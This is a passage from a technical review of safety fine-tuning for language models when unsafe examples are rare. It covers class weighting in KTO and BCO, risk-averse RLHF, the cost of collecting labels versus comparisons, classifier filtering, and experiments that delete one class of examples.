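Halving the desirable weight lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22.1 points and the GSM8K score by 6.5. This left the model well below its starting score of 46.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, though still above its starting score of 39.0 on GSM8K. Doubling the desirable weight also hurt performance, and lowered the GSM8K score by more than halving did. A value of 1.33, which is inside the recommended range, scored 7.2 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard than equal weights did.

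The sweep is rough evidence that strong weights can harm a model. MMLU and HumanEval hardly moved, and the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard happened entirely between 0.75 and 0.50. That test counts only exact matches, so some of the loss may be a change in how the model formats its answers. More importantly, all four tests measure capability, so the sweep can't show whether a heavier undesirable class made the models any safer, which is the only reason to accept such a loss. It does suggest that a modest tilt towards safety reduces capability only slightly, since the losses at 0.75 were 2.0 and 1.5 points.

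### Why the effect fades in long training

The sweep stopped after one epoch. Research on image and text classifiers suggests that the weights might have mattered much less after a hundred.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted one class more heavily than the other, by up to 256 to 1 in either direction, and trained for 1,000 epochs with nine random starts per weighting. Early in training, the share of test images that the network labeled as dogs followed the weights, but by the end it had no clear relation to them. They then took the majority label from the nine runs of each weighting. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on this label. Runs with the same weighting but different random starts agreed at a rate of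 78%, so the weights changed the final predictions about as little as the random start did.

The weights also lost their effect when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Flipping 5% of the image labels did not change the result either, so it did not depend on clean data.

The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. Let m be an example's margin, the distance of its score from the threshold on the correct side. For a large margin, cross-entropy is almost exactly e^(−m). Multiplying by a weight w gives

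w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 99 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 99, about 4.6, from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 1. But a network that can separate the two classes perfectly keeps lowering its loss by increasing every margin, and 4.6 is minor once margins reach 50. A linear classifier's boundary provably approaches the one with the widest gap on either side. Only the positions of the nearest points determine that boundary, so a weight of 99, which is equivalent to 99 copies of a point in the same place, doesn't change it.

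If a model is too simple to separate the classes, it has to misclassify some examples, and the class weights determine which ones. This is the classical argument for weighting. But language models have billions of parameters and can fit a few thousand examples perfectly.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, weighting also failed to correct class imbalance, the problem it is supposed to solve. When they removed part of one class and reduced the weight of the other to match, the network still favoured the larger class. Removing examples did change the predictions, so they suggest discarding part of the larger class instead. In the running example, cutting the safe class to 100 would leave 200 examples, about half the effective sample size that a weight of 99 gives.

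### Three ways to keep the effect

One remedy is to stop the margins from growing. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the class weights' influence with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it, presumably because it leaves large parameters unpenalized. They still had reservations about L2, because the weights' influence then depends on the strength of a penalty that has nothing to do with class balance, and nobody knows what strength is right. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiments on a smaller scale and found that L2 brought back the effect of the weights when the training data were balanced. When one class outnumbered the other by up to 16 to 1, neither the weights alone nor the weights with L2 corrected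 the imbalance.

Another remedy is to change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the exponential tail e^(−m) and replace it with a power such as 1/m. An example with weight w then has the loss w/m = 1/(m/w), so a weight of 99 divides the margin by 99 instead of subtracting 4.6 from it, and the effect stays in proportion however large the margin becomes. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that the error of a classifier trained with this weighted loss can go to zero while the widest-gap classifier's error stays above one eighth.

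In their theory, if one class is τ times as common as the other, the rare class should get a weight of about τ³, which is 970,299 at 99 to 1. In experiments on real images, they had to use smaller weights to keep training stable. The highest power of the usual weight that they could use was 3/2 when cats outnumbered dogs 10 to 1 (where the usual weight is 10), and 2 on photographs of faces. The new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy, but ordinary cross-entropy on data cut down to equal classes was a strong competitor.

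The simplest remedy is to stop early. Wang and colleagues found that this improved accuracy with both losses, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analyse why in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They replace the network with a small linear model of several common and several rare classes. Training first learns to tell the common classes apart, then common from rare, and finally the rare classes from each other. If each common class is R times the size of each rare one, the last step takes √R times as long as the first, or about ten times as long at R = 99. Weights reduce that factor to 1.3 but do not change where training ends up.

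Their experiment with four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each, followed the same order. Without weights, the network began to tell the rare digits apart only around step 183, while with weights it improved on all four together by step 70.

The weights in this analysis are inversely proportional to the square root of class size. In the running example, this gives a weight of about 10 instead of 99 and keeps an effective sample size of nearly 6,000. This compromise is attractive, but the analysis supports it only loosely. With just two classes, safe and unsafe, the linear model has only one distinction to learn, so there is no learning order to correct. The argument applies only if the classes are kinds of failure, such as fraud and weapons, which a binary label doesn't record.

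### What carries over to alignment training

Alignment training is usually short, so the fading of the weights' effect over long training is a weak objection to using them. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, whereas Byrd and Lipton had to train for more than 100 before the most extreme weights stopped having an effect. One epoch of the running example is 313 steps of 32 examples, and each unsafe response appears in only one of those steps. In KTO's sweep, changing a weight by a factor of two moved one score by 22 points, which confirms that weights have a strong effect at this stage.

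With longer training, the objection applies to KTO as well as to BCO, which uses cross-entropy. KTO's loss, 1 − σ(m), levels off for examples that the model gets badly wrong, but when m is large it is close to e^(−m), the same exponential tail as cross-entropy. A weight of 99 is again equivalent to shifting m by 4.6. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest more epochs for a model that fits hard examples poorly, but the extra training therefore reduces the effect of the class weight. They also suggest a smaller β, which slows the growth of the margins and does not have this drawback.

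In KTO, a class weight can increase the influence of severe failures relative to safe answers, but it can't make them count more than fresh failures. An unsafe response whose reward is 6 above the threshold has a gradient factor of about 0.0025. A class weight of 99 raises this to about 0.25, the same as for an ordinary safe answer at the start of training.

Extra weight also affects a language model differently from a classifier. A classifier only has to put an image on the correct side, so adding 4.6 to an already large margin doesn't change the label. In a language model, a lower reward means a lower probability. With β = 0.1, lowering the reward by a further 4.6 makes each word piece of a 300-piece response about 14% less likely on average. The weight therefore has a lasting effect on the probability of the unsafe responses in the training data. It may not change responses to new prompts,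 since Byrd and Lipton found that the weight eventually stopped affecting how a classifier labeled new images.

### Weighting the worst outputs instead of a class

A class weight is fixed before training starts, so it still applies to examples the model has already learned to avoid. Risk-averse training, a form of reinforcement learning, shifts the weight as the model changes.

Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward, and an average can hide a rare but severe failure. Suppose a developer requires the average harm score to stay below 0. Ninety-nine responses at −1 and one at +50 average −0.49, which meets the requirement. Risk-averse methods instead maximise the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the responses each get a weight of 10 and the rest get 0.

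In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this to GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. At each step, the model completes a batch of prompts, and training uses only the completions with the lowest rewards. Using only these from the start would leave the model with few successes to learn from, so they begin with a model fine-tuned on good text, train on full batches for a while, and then gradually shrink the share of each batch they use to α.

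One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Toxicity on the worst prompts also fell in two other tasks. Fluency declined slightly, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rising from 44.3 to 47.4. Narrowing the share from 40% to 20% raised the average reward on 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76, but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

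Because a batch contains many different prompts, the lowest rewards come mostly from the hardest ones. The method therefore changes both which prompts the model trains on and how much each response counts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of different shares by training copies of a very small, 70-million-parameter model with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at five values of α. They then scored each copy on the worst 20% and worst 80% of its outputs. Higher scores are better.

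| Share used in training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On harmlessness, training on the worst tenth was better in the tail and no worse overall. On sentiment, it appears to have been worse overall by 0.10, but that difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The harmlessness result appears to have no downside only because the test ignores usefulness. A model that answered every request with the same bland sentence could score well, so these figures don't measure over-refusal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α. To avoid committing to one value, they train a single model that takes α as an input, and its scores come close to those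 of separately trained models.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the single share with a condition on the whole distribution of harm. At every level of harm, the trained model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed that level. The paper reports that its method led to fewer safety violations than a method that limits average harm, with similar helpfulness. In the example above, the trained model's response at +50 would violate the condition if the reference model produces such responses less often.

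All these methods can only weight outputs that the model produces during training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it. As the model improves, it samples bad outputs less often, and their probability stops falling. A heavier penalty makes each sampled failure count for more and usually lowers average performance somewhat, but it has no direct effect on failures the model never samples.

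RePULSe trains a second model to search for low-reward outputs that the main model might still produce, and then lowers the probability of what it finds. In one experiment, a small GPT-2 model completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward, even though the search left time for only half as many updates to the main model. A developer with a fixed log of binary labels could use such a search to find new unsafe responses to label.

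## What pairs and labels cost to collect

Once a search has turned up candidate failures, someone has to judge them, which costs money whether the judgements are collected as single labels or pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that single labels are cheaper, and a pair does require reading two responses, but people are often quicker at comparing than at scoring. When failures are rare, most of the cost is in finding unsafe responses, and that cost depends little on how the judgements are recorded.

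### Speed, error and wages

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned each of the 100 workers on a task to one of two versions. In one, workers entered a number for every item, and in the other, they picked the item with the larger value from each pair. To put the errors on one scale, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. Two tasks, on taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so the researchers used the rate at which workers disagreed as the error.

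| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of 10 advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of 20 image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Areas of 25 circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in 8 paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of 10 people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
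| Distances between 16 pairs of cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of 10 piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven tasks, but the times are for the whole task, not for one answer. If each item appeared in only one pair, the people who compared gave half as many answers. On that assumption, comparing two taglines took about 50 seconds and rating one took 34, while comparing two search results took 10.5 seconds and rating one took 9.3. These two tasks are the closest to judging a chatbot's response because only they ask for an opinion about quality. None of the seven tasks asked a yes-or-no question.

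A comparison also carries less information than a score, and Shah and colleagues worked out when its lower noise makes up for this. With d items and n judgements, the best achievable squared error per item from scores is d·σ_c²/n, where σ_c is the noise in one score. For comparisons with noise σ_o, it is at most (5/κ²)·d·σ_o²/n, where κ depends on how far apart the items are and is at most 1/4. Both errors fall in proportion to 1/n, so collecting more judgements does not change which form is better. The formulas guarantee a lower error from comparisons only if their noise is below about a ninth of the noise in scores. The true threshold could be far from a ninth, because the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The more useful practical advice is to try both forms on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

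*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about effort. In its simulations, a comparison takes three or eight times as much effort as a rating because the annotator must keep two items in mind, but the paper did not measure these ratios. It also notes that with long texts, most of the work is reading, and that an annotator who has already read two items can compare them with little effort. For model responses, this suggests a ratio of about two for a pair the annotator hasn't read, and much less for a pair they have.

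Published prices per judgement are hard to find, but two papers on safety datasets from Peking University give hourly wages. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports $7.02 to $9.09, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports $8.02 to $9.07. BeaverTails prompts average 14 words and responses about 61. If an annotator reads 240 words a minute and earns $8 an hour, the reading needed for one label takes 19 seconds and costs 4.2 cents. The reading for one comparison takes 34 seconds and costs 7.6 cents, slightly less than for two labels because the annotator reads the prompt only once. These estimates exclude thinking time, training, inspection and the contractor's margin. Reading a 600-word response would cost several times as much.

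### How often annotators agree

Disagreement between workers raises the price of data, since a developer must pay for more votes or discard some of their work. BeaverTails used about 70 workers, who first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to each prompt once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Workers agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons and 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons.

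About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", so workers labelling at random in that proportion would agree 51% of the time. Workers choosing at random in a two-way comparison would agree 50% of the time. Relative to these baselines, agreement was 63% of the way from chance to perfect for the labels and 22% of the way for the harmlessness comparisons.

The agreement figures make harmlessness comparisons look less reliable than they are. Workers had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, so most of the disagreement over rankings probably concerned pairs with the same label, and when two refusals are equally good, neither ranking is a mistake. If every judgement did have a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, the figures would correspond to an error rate of 10% per label and 27% per comparison, and a comparison would need a majority vote of seven people to be as reliable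 as one person's label.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that trained in-house annotators and outside workers gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs of responses to general questions, and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other did not. Developers often discard such close calls after paying for them. Liu, Pan and colleagues note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 recorded four strengths of preference, but that training merged the two strongest and dropped the rest. In their experiments, including some tied pairs improved the reward model, which suggests that discarding close calls is wasteful.

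The wording of the question also matters. At first, the BeaverTails workers labelled and ranked responses in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch for two weeks. Much of the ranking data was unusable because people disagreed about which responses were safe. The team then separated labelling from ranking and broke the safety judgement into yes-or-no questions about 14 kinds of harm. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Over two months it rose from 60–70% to around 90%, though practice must account for some of that.

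Narrower questions also help with comparisons. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found 66.53% agreement when workers compared responses on safety alone, 69.00% on helpfulness alone, and 61.65% on overall preference. With the overall question, the share of work that passed inspection fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) checked human preferences against written principles and counted a preference as arbitrary when it went against the consensus of those principles. The rate was 28.9% for overall preferences in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In the Peking University data, it was 14.0% for safety comparisons and 20.0% for helpfulness comparisons. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles its annotators had followed, so some of the choices counted as arbitrary may have been correct under the original instructions. Still, people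 can evidently compare responses on safety fairly consistently when they judge only that.

### Ranking responses and drawing a line

Comparisons have a strong theoretical advantage when the goal is to put many items in a precise order. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, model each user as approving every item that scores above a private threshold. In their model, all users agree on the true order and never make mistakes. Even so, a user's ratings separate two items only if that user's threshold falls between them, which seldom happens when the items are nearly equal in quality.

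With n items and a much larger number m of users, the ranks can be off by a total of about 2n²/m places if thresholds and item scores have the same distribution. For 100 items, that total is about 20 places with 1,000 users and about 2 with 10,000. To keep it constant, the number of users has to grow with n², and each user must give at least one rating. Sorting by comparisons takes on the order of n·log n judgements, or roughly 660 for 100 items.

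A safety rule only requires separating safe responses from unsafe ones, not ranking them all. In the same model, a single user whose threshold matches the rule can sort 10,000 responses into safe and unsafe with 10,000 labels. Ranking them would take about 133,000 comparisons. The ranking would not show where the unsafe responses begin, so a developer would also need about 14 labels to find that point by repeatedly halving the list. Preference pairs could not produce this ranking, because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

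Ranking from ratings depends on users having many different thresholds, but in safety labelling those differences are just noise. BeaverTails tried to remove that noise by using 14 yes-or-no questions.

A label can be treated as a comparison. Dai and colleagues treat an "unsafe" label as a judgement that the response is more harmful than an imaginary one exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Fageot and colleagues likewise model a rating as a comparison with a shared threshold, which they estimate from the data. The annotator reads only one response because it is compared with a rule instead of a second response.

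Fageot and colleagues combine ratings and comparisons in one model. They simulated 100 items under a fixed budget, spending first on cheap ratings and then on comparisons between the items with high ratings. Using both worked better than using either alone. In one setting, the accuracy score rose from about 0.6 to over 0.9, and it stayed near 0.9 as long as each form received at least a tenth of the budget. The advantage depended on a measure that gave much more weight to the best items. Mixing brought no gain in their simpler simulations, which weighted all items equally and chose pairs at random.

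Safety data need to be precise near the boundary between safe and unsafe responses rather than among the best ones. A sensible adaptation would be to label every response and then compare only the borderline ones, but the simulations did not test this.

### The price of a hundred failures

The calculation that follows is original and does not come from any of these studies. Suppose that 1% of responses are unsafe, whatever the prompt. A developer who wants 100 unsafe labels has to read about 10,000 responses. If the developer instead collects two random responses to each prompt and has people compare them, the chance that a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response is

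2 · 0.01 · 0.99 = 1.98%

Collecting a hundred such pairs costs about the same as collecting the labels. The pairs take about 5,050 comparisons, which means reading 10,100 responses. At the BeaverTails reading times, that takes 48 hours and costs about $380, compared with 52 hours and about $420 for the labels.

In about 4,950 of the 5,050 pairs, both responses are safe. The comparison records don't distinguish these from the hundred or so pairs that contain an unsafe response, so someone has to label the responses as well.

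Labeling responses before pairing them is simpler. When an annotator finds an unsafe response, the developer samples another response to the same prompt, which is safe 99 times out of 100. Giving all 100 unsafe responses a safe partner adds about 101 readings to the original 10,000. Finding the failures therefore accounts for 99% of the reading here, contrary to the common claim that pairs take the most effort. Anyone training on binary labels has reason to collect the safe partners too, because safe responses to the same prompts keep the topic from revealing the label.

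As the model improves, finding unsafe responses requires more reading. Dai and colleagues cut the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. At those rates, finding 100 unsafe responses would require reading about 190 responses before training and 4,080 after it. From the second round on, the researchers attacked the model themselves to find prompts on which it still failed.

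Collecting several responses per prompt can make pairs look much cheaper than they are. Dai and colleagues collected three to six, and k responses give k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so six give 15. At a 1% failure rate, getting 100 mixed pairs then requires reading only about 2,020 responses. But only about 20 of those responses are unsafe, and each is paired with about five safe ones, so 80 of the 100 pairs mostly repeat failures already found in the other 20.

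### When failures cluster

Failures are seldom spread evenly across prompts. Suppose they all occur on certain prompts, where the model fails with probability q, and the overall failure rate is still 1%. A random pair is then mixed with probability 0.02 · (1 − q). Mixed pairs become rarer as q rises because both responses to a bad prompt are more likely to be unsafe.

| Failure rate on affected prompts | Share of prompts affected | Labels for 100 unsafe responses | Extra readings to find safe partners | Random comparisons for 100 mixed pairs |
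|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 10,000 | 101 | 5,050 |
| 50% | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 1.01% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

When unsafe responses cluster on certain prompts, collecting pairs through random comparisons becomes impractical. Clustering hardly affects a developer who labels responses first and then samples safe partners for the unsafe ones, unless the model fails almost every time on those prompts. At a 90% failure rate, finding the partners adds a tenth to the number of responses the developer must read. At 99%, it doubles that number, and if a prompt always gets an unsafe response, no amount of sampling will produce a safe one.

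When the model rarely produces a safe response, a person can write one. If writing a response takes ten minutes, about as long as reading 32 short ones, then writing is faster than sampling once the model fails on more than about 97% of attempts. At $8 an hour, a hundred written responses would cost $133, a third of the cost of the original search. If the subject requires a specialist at $100 an hour, they would cost about $1,670, making the pairs the most expensive part of the collection.

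Clustering also helps, because a developer who knows which prompts are affected can skip the others. On prompts where the model fails half the time, 200 readings are enough for 100 unsafe labels, and another 200 are enough to find a safe response to pair with each one. Labels have their clearest advantage on these prompts, since pairs take twice as many readings, but the saving matters least here because the whole job takes about two hours.

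### Safe partners and labels from models

A developer can ask a model to write the safe response before paying a person to do it. A stronger model may succeed where the trained one fails. The same model may also succeed with extra instructions, as Claude Fable 5.1 usually did with Anthropic's chat system prompt. If a trick defeats the model even with such instructions, the developer can give the model writing the safe response a plain description of the request and ask for a good refusal.

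Such partners cost almost nothing, but they may differ from the unsafe response in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in safety. The model can then learn the difference in style. A batch of identical curt refusals would also teach it to refuse curtly. Someone should read at least a sample of the partners. Reading 100 takes half an hour.

AI labels save more, because they reduce the cost of the search itself. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens (word pieces), a model that reads 1,000 tokens per response can label 10,000 responses for $20. AI can also reduce the cost of inspection. Human inspectors had become the main bottleneck on BeaverTails, so for PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest labels to the annotators and make the first check of their work. GPT-4's judgments matched the researchers' 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the crowdworkers'. These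 figures do not separate labels from comparisons.

An agreement rate of 86% is too low when only 1% of responses are unsafe, because false alarms would far outnumber real failures. It is safer to use AI labels as a filter and have people read the responses it flags. Ji and colleagues tested several safety classifiers on their own data. The table applies the error rates they measured to 10,000 responses, 100 of them unsafe.

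| Classifier | Unsafe responses caught | False alarms | Responses left for people to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF classifier | 94 | 757 | 851 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87 | 1,059 | 1,146 |
| Llama Guard | 59 | 548 | 607 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The best of these 2024 classifiers would cut the amount people have to read by 91% but miss six failures. It was tested on the kind of data it was trained on, which helped its results. However, the test prompts were mostly harmful, and ordinary questions about cooking or spreadsheets should cause fewer false alarms.

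Even six missed failures are a concern, because if nobody reads the unflagged responses, the failures enter the training data labelled safe, and the loss makes the model more likely to produce them. A classifier also tends to miss the kinds of harm it was not trained to recognise, so the six are not a random sample of failures. Finding them by spot checks is slow, because a person would have to read about 1,500 of the 9,149 unflagged responses for each one found.

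## Experiments that remove most of one class of example

If unsafe responses are this hard to find, a developer will want to know how few are enough. The usual evidence that training on binary labels works when one class is scarce comes from experiments that start with a balanced dataset, delete most of one class and train on the rest. The best-known of these experiments deleted good examples, so it did not test the shortage of bad examples that safety teams face.

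### Deleting good responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depends on paired data. Their data came from preference collections, so every undesirable response had a desirable counterpart for the same prompt, and KTO might have benefited from this even though its loss treats the two separately. Before training Llama-7B, they therefore deleted a random share of the desirable responses, up to 90%, and kept all the undesirable ones. At 90%, undesirable responses outnumbered desirable ones ten to one, and most no longer had a desirable counterpart. Following their class-weight rule, they gave each remaining desirable response a weight of 13.33.

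GPT-4 judged the model's answers against the responses that would have been the SFT targets, on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. KTO beat DPO even though it used only 1,100 responses for every 1,000 pairs in the dataset, while DPO used all 2,000.

The DPO model may have been a weak baseline. The test description does not specify whether it had gone through SFT first. Without SFT, DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, and with all the data, KTO alone was already significantly better than DPO alone on Llama-7B. With SFT, no alignment method added much at this size, so KTO only had to avoid making the model worse.

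The imbalance was also mild compared with that in typical safety data. With 1,000 undesirable responses at a weight of 1 and 100 desirable ones at 13.33, the effective sample size is 290, or 26% of the examples. In the running example, which uses a weight of 99, the effective sample size is only 4% of the examples.

The larger problem is that the Llama-7B test made good responses scarce and kept every bad one, while the running example has 99 safe responses for each unsafe one. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model that copes with few examples of what to write would also cope with few examples of what to avoid.

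### One response per prompt

A second test by Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the pairing without making either class rare. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers, and in one version kept a single response to each prompt. This cut the data by 72%, so the full set must have had about 3.6 responses per prompt. The scores are again win rates against the SFT targets:

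| Model | Win rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before alignment | 52.5% | 48.8–56.2% |
| DPO | 60.0% | 56.3–63.7% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% | 61.6–68.8% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% | 59.5–66.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the official version | 62.1% | 59.0–65.2% |

On the reduced data, KTO scored 3.1 points higher than DPO, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two scores are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +8 points. The result supports the claim that KTO does about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it does better.

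On UltraFeedback the gap was wider. KTO, trained on one response per prompt and so on half the data, scored 50.0 on the GSM8K mathematics test and 49.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, against 40.0 and 44.1 for DPO. DPO was again a weak baseline, barely improving on the starting model's 39.0 on GSM8K and falling slightly below its 46.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. The comparison may also understate KTO's performance, because all methods used DPO's usual learning rate (the size of each training step), and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best at two to ten times that rate.

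Both experiments are good evidence that training doesn't need two responses to the same prompt. For a developer with 10,000 labelled responses to 10,000 different prompts, the lack of pairs is therefore probably not a serious obstacle, at least for general quality. The experiments aren't evidence about rare classes, since nothing in the procedure favoured one label over the other.

### Deleting undesirable responses

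The closest test to the safety problem comes from the paper on PRO, a loss built on the two-part split of the DPO loss described earlier. PRO keeps the part that uses the annotator's judgement. It replaces the other part, the regularizer, with an approximation of the complete regularizer, which limits the gaps between all possible responses to a prompt. PRO can learn from pairs, binary labels or scores.

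PRO's developers trained Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, on Anthropic-HH, a collection of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. In one experiment they kept all the desired responses and only 1% of the undesired ones. That leaves 100 good responses for each bad one, almost exactly the balance of the running example. In another they kept all the undesired responses and 1% of the desired ones. The win rates were:

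| Responses kept | KTO | PRO, binary version | PRO with a stronger regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desired, 1% of undesired | 48.3% | 48.9% | – |
| 1% of desired, all undesired | 22.6% | 5.6% | 57.2% |

The two losses performed almost equally when there were few undesired responses, but both did far worse when there were few desired ones. KTO fell to 22.6% in that case, which suggests that the Llama-7B result, obtained with a tenth of the desired responses, may not hold with only a hundredth. However, the model and the data also differed between the two experiments.

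PRO probably collapsed to 5.6% because its push against an undesired response stays equally strong however unlikely the response becomes, and only the regularizer stops it. When nearly every example is undesired, a weak regularizer lets the model drift far from the reference model, with very little to steer it towards good text. KTO's push fades on its own as the response becomes less likely, which may be why KTO fell less far.

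Strengthening the regularizer raised PRO by 51.6 points, three times the gap between PRO and KTO in the same row, so a ranking of losses at a single setting is weak evidence of which loss tolerates imbalance. The 57.2% also doesn't show that a shortage of good responses is the easier problem, because the regularizer was strengthened to fix that case and the first row has no figure for a stronger regularizer.

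The first row is limited evidence about safety. It has the right ratio for rare unsafe examples, but the undesired responses in Anthropic-HH are the ones that lost comparisons. Many lost because they were less helpful, and some responses that won harmlessness comparisons are still harmful, only less so than the alternative. Random deletion removes unhelpful answers and dangerous ones at the same rate.

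The experiment also kept every desired response, including those to the many harmful prompts. This is the mildest form of the shortage, like the log with 5,000 harmful prompts and 100 failures. A developer with only 200 harmful prompts also has few good responses to harmful prompts, and deleting undesired responses from Anthropic-HH does not reproduce that second shortage.

The PRO paper also found that KTO's responses grew longer, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues had reported that KTO kept length roughly constant, in contrast to DPO without SFT. Human and automatic judges often favour longer answers, so part of a win rate may reflect length rather than what the model learned from the labels.

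### Why losing bad examples costs less

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, found the same asymmetry in a different kind of model. A diffusion language model starts with a response of only blanks and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Nobody can compute the exact probability of the finished response, so Jindal and colleagues used an estimated lower bound on the log probability in the KTO loss.

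Jindal and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on kto-mix-14k, a set of about 13,500 labelled responses, after removing examples from either the desirable or the undesirable class. They weighted the examples so that the two classes had equal total weight. Removing examples from either class lowered the model's win rate against its starting version, but removing desirable examples lowered it much more. They connect this result with KTO's class-weight rule, which also favours the desirable class.

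A small calculation shows why one might expect this. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a good response 30% of the time, a bad one 30% of the time, and various others the remaining 40%. If training raises the good response to 90% and the others shrink in proportion, the bad one falls to 4%. If training instead lowers the bad response to 3% and the others grow in proportion, the good one rises only to 42%. Raising the good response therefore also makes the bad one rare, while lowering the bad one mostly shifts probability to responses that nobody has judged.

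A safe response to a harmful prompt can suppress the unsafe one nearly as well as an unsafe label can, so a developer with many safe responses to harmful prompts may lose little when unsafe labels are scarce. However, the calculation covers only a single prompt, and safe answers about cooking don't make instructions for breaking into a neighbour's wifi less likely.

The "undesirable" responses in kto-mix-14k were also not very bad. When GPT-4o mini compared them with LLaDA's own answers to the same prompts, they won 47.3% of the time, counting ties as half. The desirable responses won 70.1%. An undesirable label in this dataset therefore marks an answer about as good as the model already writes, so it is unsurprising that the model doesn't need most of them. Labelling working instructions for a weapon as undesirable gives the model different information, which it may not get from anywhere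 else.

The method's threshold could also have made undesirable examples look less useful than they are. Jindal and colleagues set it to the average reward of the batch, whereas standard KTO uses mismatched responses. As Ma and colleagues warned for BCO, such an average moves towards the larger class and weakens the training signal from the rarer one, so equal total weights don't give the classes equal influence. Desirable responses are weakened in the same way when they are rare, so the threshold alone can't explain the asymmetry, but it does make the study an imperfect guide to standard KTO.

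### Good labels from one task and bad labels from another

In all these experiments, the examples of both classes came from the same mixture of prompts. This is rarely true of real feedback and almost never true of safety labels, because unsafe responses occur mainly on harmful prompts. Jung and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by keeping the two classes equal in size and varying how many prompts the classes had in common.

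Their good responses came mainly from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users, and their bad ones mainly from FLAN, a collection of standard language-processing tasks. They varied the share of the data in which a good and a bad response answered the same prompt. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small model that had already been through SFT, and compared its answers on 300 prompts from each task with those of Llama-2-7b-chat.

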